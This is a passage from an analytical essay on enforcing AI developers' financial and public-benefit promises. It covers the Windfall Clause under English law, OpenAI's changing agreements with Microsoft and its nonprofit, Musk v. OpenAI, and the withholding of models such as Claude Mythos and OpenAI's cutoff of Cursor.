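O'Keefe's "gold standard" is to securitise the payments, which means turning the right to receive them into an asset that investors can trade. He doesn't explain why this would make enforcement easier, but one likely reason is that wealthy investors would own part of the claim and would pay to defend it. A developer that cheated them might also find it harder to borrow. Some US states securitised their tobacco settlement payments in a similar way. But investors would pay little for a promise that will probably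 never be worth anything, so a distributor that sold its rights early would give up most of the windfall in exchange for better enforcement.

The critique also helped to inspire O'Keefe's work on law-following AI, meaning AI systems that refuse to break the law even for their owner.

### What an English court could do

The law student's analysis of remedies is part of an unfinished series of posts about the Clause in seven common-law jurisdictions. The student shelved the series in 2023 because of other research. Another post in the series, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, covers English law more generally. The student recommends getting an experienced barrister's opinion before relying on any of it.

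English law protects the distributor least if the developer breaks the contract before the windfall arrives. For example, the developer might sell a promising AI system to a company that never signed the clause. The distributor would then have lost only a chance of future payments, which a sceptical judge may dismiss as too speculative.

The student accepts that a court would have little doubt about a windfall that had already occurred, and sees no such problem with a claim for overdue payments. But the student excludes an action in debt, a claim for a fixed sum that is already due, reasoning that the amount would always be too speculative. This seems too pessimistic. If the contract contains a formula and the developer has published its profits, the distributor can calculate what it is owed, and the lawsuit looks fairly ordinary apart from the size of the sum.

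Specific performance would avoid the need to estimate losses, but the student gives three reasons a judge might refuse it. The Clause is a promise to pay money, so the judge may think damages are good enough. English courts also won't order specific performance of a promise for which the other side gave nothing in return, so the distributor would have to promise the developer something, such as publicity. And a judge won't make the developer break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

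The third reason creates the most worrying loophole the student describes. In it, a large shareholder believes that one of the developer's business units has an 80% chance of triggering the Clause soon, but few others know or believe this. The shareholder pushes the developer to sell the unit to another company at today's modest price, in exchange for shares in the buyer. The developer then distributes those shares to its own shareholders, who keep any windfall, and the Clause no longer applies to it. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth, that this was enough to trigger the Clause, that the developer broke its obligations deliberately or carelessly, and that the buyer acted in bad faith.

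O'Keefe and colleagues argued that no sensible developer would sell its AI for less than it was worth. In the student's example, the low price is deliberate, because the same shareholders end up owning the AI. An English court could disregard a sham company set up for this purpose. It can also reverse a sale meant to cheat creditors, but only if the price was much too low, and the distributor would again have to prove what the AI was worth.

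A duty to act in good faith might stop such a sale, and the report relies on one to close some loopholes. American courts read this duty into contracts, but English courts rarely do, and the Court of Appeal has interpreted even a written good-faith clause very narrowly. The student therefore recommends listing specific prohibitions as well. For example, the contract could require the developer to give a day's notice before transferring intellectual property to another company in exchange for shares. That would give the distributor time to seek an injunction. Without notice, it would learn of an instant transfer only afterwards.

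The student suggests dealing with sceptical judges by letting a panel of experts in AI, economics and law decide how large the losses are. Courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the developer would want sceptics on the panel, experts disagree widely about the pace of AI progress, and the developer would know more about its own prospects than any panel member.

The contract could also include what the student calls a basis clause, in which both sides agree that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the developer could not claim the opposite in court. But under the English rule against penalties, judges strike out a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A judge who thought a windfall very unlikely might see a multi-billion-pound award as such a punishment. The student thinks a court would more likely than not refuse to enforce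 a basis clause.

There is also a small risk that competition law would void the Clause. If many developers signed and publicly urged others to follow, the UK regulator might treat this as unlawful coordination, because each company would be revealing something about its future behaviour to its rivals. The student therefore advises developers not to publicise their signatures loudly. But goodwill is one of the main reasons to sign, and a company earns little of it if few people know it has signed.

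### When breaking the promise is cheaper

The student also worries about efficient breach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer owes $1 trillion and would spend $10 billion on litigation if it refused to pay. Let p be the chance that a court makes it pay in full. Refusing then costs the developer, on average, $10 billion plus p times $1 trillion. This is less than $1 trillion whenever p is below 99%, so a developer that cared only about money would refuse if it had more than a 1% chance of avoiding payment.

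The table shows how different contract terms would change this.

| Arrangement | Average cost of refusing ($ billion) | Refusing is cheaper if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays only what it owed | 10 + 1,000p | 99% |
| It also pays the distributor's $10 billion legal bill if it loses | 10 + 1,010p | 98% |
| It pays triple if it loses | 10 + 3,000p | 33% |
| Others hold $600 billion of its assets as collateral | 610 + 400p | 97.5% |
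| Others hold the full $1 trillion as collateral | 1,010 | never |

Making the developer pay both sides' legal fees helps the distributor afford a lawsuit, but it barely deters the developer. Triple damages would deter it far more, but a contract probably couldn't impose them, because judges in England and the United States refuse to enforce contractual penalties. US antitrust statutes provide for triple damages, so a legislature could do the same for broken windfall promises.

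Collateral reduces what the developer can gain by refusing to pay. If an independent trustee holds $600 billion, the developer still has a reason to fight over the rest, but with an even chance of losing, it would save an average of $190 billion instead of $490 billion. If the trustee holds the full amount and hands it to the distributor on default, the developer has to sue to get it back. It might well do so if it saw more than a 1% chance of winning, but the distributor would have the money in the meantime.

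Who has the money during a lawsuit can matter more than who wins. Suppose the developer is certain to lose after five years and can earn 20% a year on its money until then. If the court adds 8% interest a year, the developer will eventually owe about $1.47 trillion, but it can cover that by setting aside about $590 billion today. With legal fees, refusing to pay costs it $600 billion, while paying immediately would cost $1 trillion. A developer in Davidson's scenario, whose capital at least doubles every year, would gain far more from the delay.

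The example leaves out some reasons to keep the promise. The student notes that a developer that broke it might lose good publicity and employee goodwill and face more political risk, and that some of its shareholders and senior staff may sincerely want to keep it. These reasons could outweigh a small financial gain, but it's much less clear that they would outweigh hundreds of billions of dollars, especially for a developer whose customers can't switch to a rival.

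### Shares instead of cash

No developer could post a trillion dollars of collateral before earning a windfall, but it could hand over an asset that becomes valuable only if the company does. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor bonds that convert into shares once profits pass a threshold. The student independently recommends considering a clause based on shares.

English judges are more willing to order specific performance for shares than for money, because they treat some shares as unique. If the developer's ordinary shares trade on a stock exchange, the contract would have to promise a special class that nobody can buy elsewhere. It would be even safer for the developer to issue the shares to a trustee when it signs. The distributor would then already own its part of the company, and the developer would have to act to take it away.

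A developer could still try to make the distributor's shares worthless. Under the report's proposal, signatories could raise new money by issuing preferred shares with a better claim to windfall profits than the distributor's, and a developer might misuse this by issuing them to its friends. The distributor's shares would also carry no votes, and a company can go for years without paying a dividend. The distributor would have grounds to sue, because directors would owe it the same duties as other shareholders, but enforcement would then depend on the courts again. In England, a developer might be unable to issue the distributor's shares if its constitution didn't allow for them and its existing shareholders refused to change it.

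### Adoption and later proposals

OpenAI appears to have come closer to a Windfall Clause than any other leading developer, with its former cap on investors' profits. The cap limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Even the report *The Windfall Clause* expresses only limited confidence that companies ought to adopt one.

Later proposals mostly try to make sharing start sooner. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, the Collective Intelligence Project objects that the Clause takes effect only after AI has already made a few people extremely rich. The Project prefers predistribution, or spreading wealth more evenly from the start instead of collecting some of it afterwards. This would also make enforcement easier, because the company facing a court would still have strong competitors and need its customers.

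O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a similar idea, a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to everyone. They thought companies would get used to obligations that began immediately, and might resist them less than ones that began only with the windfall. But an immediate obligation costs a company money now, while the Windfall Clause is cheap to sign because the company will probably never have to pay.

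## OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft and to its charity

In its early years, OpenAI made promises that, like a Windfall Clause, would have mattered most if it became extremely successful. It gave Microsoft rights to its technology until OpenAI built AGI. It told the public that a charity would govern AGI and receive any profits above a cap. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had renegotiated or dropped most of these terms, and no court had decided whether the charity's purpose allowed these changes.

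### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later history of that phrase. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

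The two companies therefore had to agree on what AGI was. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The news site The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

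OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare this too early. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return, cutting ties with them, and using a superintelligent AI to solve humanity's problems. In his scenario, the investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to these terms.

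The clause was also supposed to protect the charity. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, quotes the company's earlier commitment that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Because Microsoft's licence stopped at AGI, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the clause in October 2025 and appear to have removed it in April 2026. The table compares the terms announced in October (OpenAI, 2025) with those announced on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026).

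| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The announced terms no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
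| Selling access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any cloud provider |

A licence that includes later models could limit OpenAI's ability to keep technology for itself, since Microsoft would have a right to use it. But under the October terms, models meant only for internal use counted as research, and Microsoft's rights to research would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, and the published summary doesn't explain how that fits with the rule for internal models. OpenAI's April announcement doesn't mention research rights. So it is unclear whether Microsoft could demand a powerful model that OpenAI never released.

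### Why a one-sided trigger is hard to enforce

If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2024 and cut Microsoft off, Microsoft could have sued, but it would have had to show that OpenAI's system did not outperform people at most economically valuable work. The judge would have had to decide which jobs count, how to measure performance in them, and how much human help an "autonomous" system may have. OpenAI would have held most of the evidence. And if a contract leaves a decision to one side, a court may ask only whether that side decided honestly, so Microsoft could have lost even if OpenAI was wrong.

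The $100 billion test was less precise than it sounds. It concerned what a system was able to earn rather than what it had earned, so a court would have had to judge a forecast. Similar forecasts make damages for breach of a Windfall Clause hard to calculate.

OpenAI could also have harmed its charity by never declaring AGI. If its managers preferred to keep selling its technology with Microsoft, they could have called every new model a step towards AGI. Microsoft would have had no reason to object, and the charity would never have received what OpenAI had reserved for it.

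The expert panel could only verify a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had already made, so it protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but not from OpenAI's failure to make one. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use, or how they defined AGI. The article also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the October deal.

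The April terms are much easier to enforce because they depend on dates and payment totals, which judges and accountants can check without a theory of intelligence.

### The dispute over Amazon

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon, which also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. The two companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for AWS customers.

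The word "stateful" mattered because of Microsoft's contract. A stateful service retains information from earlier requests, rather than handling each one separately as a stateless service does. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Azure was still the exclusive provider of *stateless* access to its models through an API, the interface other software uses to access a model. The companies also said that the definition of AGI had not changed and that their agreements had "always contemplated" partnerships like the one with Amazon.

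Within three weeks, Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Microsoft executives thought the Amazon plan would violate the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it." The joint statement would have been awkward for Microsoft in court, though it specified that any stateless calls from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure.

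Microsoft renegotiated its deal with OpenAI instead of suing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, relying on The Information, reports that the Amazon plan prompted the renegotiation and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, handled it personally. OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer had to give OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would no longer end if AGI was achieved.

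### What each side could threaten

Microsoft was in a stronger position in October 2025 than in April 2026. OpenAI needed its consent to restructure, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if it didn't finish by the end of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), the Japanese investor SoftBank had also made a $22.5 billion funding round conditional on the restructuring. Microsoft could block the restructuring without going to court by refusing its consent. It obtained the expert panel and the rights to later models, but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

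By April 2026, OpenAI had completed the restructuring and found another large partner. Microsoft could still threaten to sue, which probably gave it some leverage. It could have sought an injunction against selling through AWS, which is easier for a court to supervise than an order to run a business. A lawsuit might also have delayed Frontier or disrupted OpenAI's plans to go public.

But Microsoft would have been suing one of its best customers, a company in which it owned about 27% of the shares. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. In her view, Microsoft seemed to be using the amendment to formally approve what was already happening.

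The contract still helped Microsoft, which got a better bargain than it would have without one. Companies often settle because both expect a court to enforce at least some of the contract. But no court ruled on whether Microsoft's exclusive rights covered the Amazon service, so the episode can't show that a court would have upheld them.

Both companies also had alternatives. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, thought neither was in a clear leadership position any more, and his colleague David Berry pointed out that Microsoft was working with Anthropic. If OpenAI had held a decisive lead, it would have needed Microsoft's money and data centres less, and Microsoft could not have found an equally good model elsewhere. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would also have risen in value if OpenAI drove other companies out of business, so Microsoft would have been unlikely to go to court to stop it.

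### A charity with a profit cap

OpenAI's obligations to its charity predate those to Microsoft. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* includes a 2015 message in which Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI that December as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

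According to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control in 2019 because training AI models was expensive. Any profits above 100 times an investor's stake would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying they had lost confidence in his candour. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, its main partner, pressed for his return, and the directors could not run the company without them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had been replaced. Murray and Andhov, both law academics, conclude that the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable failed.

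In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company and run charitable projects in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California questioned the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the profit cap. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". He thought it no longer did, because there were now many great AGI companies. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected easier access to capital to help with acquisitions.

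Altman was right about the competition, since OpenAI's later leads lasted months at most. But if competition kept profits modest, the cap would rarely have applied, and investors would have gained little from its removal. Investors presumably disliked the cap because they saw some chance of an enormous return, which other AI developers didn't ask them to give up.

Investors' returns may also have been closer to the cap than "100 times" suggests. If the report about the $100 billion test is correct, OpenAI's earliest investors could earn at most $100 billion in total. After the restructuring, Microsoft's stake alone was worth about $135 billion. The comparison is rough because OpenAI never published the details of its caps.

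### What the charity received in exchange

The restructuring, completed on October 28, 2025, turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's shares in the company at about $130 billion. According to Not For Private Gain, this stake was 26% of the company, whereas the nonprofit had previously owned a reported 2% plus the right to all profits above the caps.

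Whether the charity gained from the new arrangement depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the other recipients would have reached their old profit caps once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in total. The charity would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion and everything after it under the old arrangement, whereas it would receive 26% of all profits under the new one.

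| Total profits paid out | Charity's share under the old arrangement | Charity's share under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the charity does better under the new arrangement until total profits reach about $1.3 trillion, and much worse after that. Different caps would change that figure but not the pattern. The charity gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for far more money if OpenAI is merely very successful.

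The table leaves out a warrant, which entitles the Foundation to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant could replace some of the lost windfall, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

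### The attorneys general's conditions

The beneficiaries of a charity for all of humanity cannot easily sue it, but under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent over a year examining OpenAI's plans with her own lawyers and financial adviser. She agreed not to object only after OpenAI accepted conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a similar agreement with the nonprofit and published it in full (California Attorney General, 2025).

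The main conditions are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and staff for its charitable work.
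- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a move of its headquarters out of the state.

OpenAI also has to report publicly on its progress every year and send senior staff to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This is unusually enforceable for an AI developer's promise to the public, because Bonta has the right to sue, receives information before major changes, and knows which court to use. The notice period works like the one the law student recommended for the Windfall Clause, since it gives Bonta time to seek an injunction before a deal closes.

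The nonprofit's independence is less certain. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The board tried to in 2023 and failed, which supports his argument more than it refutes it. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions require the nonprofit to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board within a year, but the company's directors would still largely be supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

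The safety committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published. Outside safety and security, the directors can weigh profits against the mission. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as one example.

None of the conditions deals directly with withholding a model. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it has no express power to make OpenAI release one. If OpenAI used its best model only to run its own businesses, an attorney general could argue that this didn't benefit all of humanity. The Charter, which the company must also use as its guiding principles, promises broadly distributed benefits and help for a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. But a court would have to derive a specific duty to share from those general words, and the agreements don't define one.

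### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in August 2024. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use the donations for the charity's purpose, and unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) recounts.

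Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), to remove Altman and Brockman. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he sought $150 billion, which would have gone to a charitable trust. Musk's expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

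An award for unjust enrichment is based on the defendant's gain rather than the claimant's loss. If a court had accepted the expert's figure, OpenAI's success would have increased the award, making efficient breach much less attractive. Such an award would be well suited to a promise to share a windfall. But Musk first had to show that he had sued in time.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that he sued too late, because he stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early on this ground, because she considered it a factual dispute for the jury.

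On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had brought his claims too late. Under the verdict form, they had to stop there, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and no court has decided whether it betrayed its mission. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and formally adopted it two days later. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

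OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, denied that the result was a technicality. He said Musk, who founded the rival developer xAI in 2023, had held his claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor. Time limits exist partly to prevent this, but they work badly when a company abandons a promise gradually. In 2019 a donor could see a new subsidiary, but the nonprofit still controlled it and its investors' returns were still capped. A lawsuit then might have looked premature, and by the time the change was obvious, the jury thought it was too late to sue.

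Musk announced that he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk also has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, unless she enters one early for the claims already decided, as he asked her to do on May 19. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, reports that by mid-August she had not ruled on that request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The xAI appeal to the Ninth Circuit reported in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* is in a separate case about trade secrets.

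The rest of Musk's lawsuit continues. He and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example through exclusive licences and limits on investment in rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because of "fierce competition" in AI, but she did not dismiss them. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims.

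### A partner, a donor and a public official

Microsoft was the best equipped to enforce OpenAI's promise to it. It had a detailed contract, plenty of money and enough contact with OpenAI to notice a breach. But a partner enforces a promise for its own benefit and can trade it away. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract had protected the charity as well, but it was Microsoft that bargained with OpenAI for better terms. In October 2025, Microsoft gained access to models built after AGI, and the charity could no longer keep AGI off the market.

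Unlike most donors, Musk could afford a long trial. But he had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and he had to explain to a jury why he waited to sue until he owned a competitor. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

The attorneys general achieved more for the public than either of them, and did so without a trial. Like Microsoft, they intervened while OpenAI still needed them not to object. Now that the restructuring is complete, they would have to notice a violation and go to court. Their first test would probably be a safety decision made in private, and only OpenAI's own records would show whether the directors had considered profits.

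A state may also be reluctant to upset a company that employs many of its residents. According to the California agreement, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and the agreement's first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. This gives Bonta some power, because the company stays within reach of Californian courts, but it also gives OpenAI some, because it could threaten to leave. That threat would be far more serious from a developer that produced a large part of California's income.

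### Adaptation or escape

OpenAI's defenders regard the changes as a reasonable response to events its founders didn't foresee. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) praised the restructuring for keeping a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete in a rapidly changing market. OpenAI had no business plan in 2015, and a charity that could not pay for computing power would have had little influence over AGI. Officials representing the public reviewed the restructuring and got the original proposal changed.

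Critics answer that the promises were meant to stop OpenAI from putting money first once there was a lot of it. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023, and asked the two attorneys general to reject the plan. Not For Private Gain was less severe, calling the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission.

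The Microsoft amendments look like ordinary contract changes. Both companies consented, had good lawyers, and got something they wanted. The changes to the charity's rights are harder to defend, because the public could not consent and most of the directors who agreed on its behalf also served the company. The attorneys general's approval is strong support for these changes, but the officials mainly preserved control over safety. The charity lost its right to govern AGI and its claim to profits above the caps, the two terms that would have mattered most if OpenAI had gained a decisive lead.

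OpenAI could have limited the cap to extreme profits, such as those above the Windfall Clause's threshold of 1% of gross world product, instead of dropping it completely, and still raised money in a competitive market. If Altman was right about the competition, such a cap would have cost investors almost nothing.

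## Withholding models and cutting off rivals

Microsoft could bargain with OpenAI because its contract gave it rights for years to come. Most companies that build products on another company's AI models have less protection, and the developer can often stop supplying them without breaking any promise. In August 2026, OpenAI set out to stop supplying Cursor in this way. Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets users choose among models from several developers.

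### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, having already absorbed xAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to the post, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that it had to be more careful about who used its next model, Astra. It proposed to cut Cursor off on November 12, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and to supply no new models in the meantime.

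The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so SpaceX probably had no claim for default. European rules on switching cloud providers would not have helped either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, not those whose provider cuts them off.

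Cursor could have survived losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5% of its user traffic, though he complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that users could still have reached the models with their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

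OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, 2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, got all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

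OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just bought and perhaps to rent data centres to OpenAI. If this is right, the two companies settled because each had something the other wanted. A developer with a decisive lead would have had much less reason to settle.

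### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic had placed much more severe limits on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April but offered only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic said AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. The project began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

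In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison had no access, but he found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Later versions stayed restricted too, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

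The list of partners is good evidence that safety was a real reason for withholding the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them, and Google develops competing models. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud executive, announced that selected Google customers could use Mythos Preview through Google's platform. A company that only wanted to keep a commercial advantage would be unlikely to start by giving its best model to a competitor.

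A restriction made for safety can also benefit the developer commercially. Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos to build products while most companies selling similar products could not. Anthropic would have this advantage whatever its motive was, and a court trying to separate safety reasons from commercial ones would depend mostly on the company's internal records.

Outsiders can better judge why a developer withholds a model by watching its conduct over time. If the reason is safety, the developer should widen access as safeguards improve, and careful competitors should be able to get it. If the reason is commercial, the developer will refuse competitors however careful they are.

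The Cursor case is harder to judge by this standard. OpenAI had a specific complaint about Musk's companies, but a change of owner triggered the notice, and OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market analyst's view, describes the withdrawal as turning model access into a means of competing. OpenAI was also willing to let people use its models inside Cursor with their own accounts, which suggests it worried more about its contract with SpaceX than about any danger from the tool.

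### When withholding pays

In July 2026, the technology newsletter Big Technology argued in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that AI developers might soon stop selling their best models. It said the right choice depends on the size of a developer's lead. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup, because customers have nowhere else to go. If several are tied, none can charge much for a model, and they should sell products built on their models instead. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older technology. The newsletter put OpenAI and Anthropic in this last position.

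The newsletter also gives reasons to doubt that a developer would hoard its best model. Doing so would probably destroy its income from selling access, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea that week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

Another problem is that the median lead in Epoch AI's index was about seven weeks, which is very little time to build a product and win customers. After that, competitors can buy an equally good model from someone else. Withholding a model for commercial reasons therefore seems most useful when the lead is many months, longer than the narrow lead Big Technology had in mind.

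The advice to sell during a long lead rests on a standard argument about monopoly. If a model adds $1 million a year to a law firm's profits, the model's only supplier can charge the firm nearly $1 million a year without learning how to run a law firm. But the supplier may do better by entering the legal market if its AI can do the whole job without the firm's lawyers. It may also fear that customers will use the model's answers to train their own models.

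Like DevCo, a developer far ahead of its rivals can keep its newest model to itself and sell an older one at a monopoly price. Customers will pay for the older model if it is still better than anything rivals offer. A long lead therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders will get the best model.

Competition doesn't guarantee that any company will sell access to its models. In a debate about whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one, participants sketched a toy model in which nobody sells. Each company would have to spend $10 million on customer systems and misuse monitoring before it could sell anything. A single seller could earn $100 million by charging a monopoly price. With two or more sellers, competition would push the price down to the cost of running the model, and nobody would recover the $10 million.

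| Number of companies selling | Result for each seller | Result for each company that doesn't sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 |
| One | $90 million profit | $0 |
| Two or more | $10 million loss | $0 |

Every company would like to be the only seller, but each would rather nobody sold than several did. If they all expect one company's entry to bring in the rest, they may all stay out without agreeing to. This restraint is fragile, because while nobody is selling, any company could gain $90 million by entering if the others were slow to respond. If five companies each decide at random, with odds that make selling and not selling equally profitable on average, each sells about 44% of the time and nobody sells about 6% of the time.

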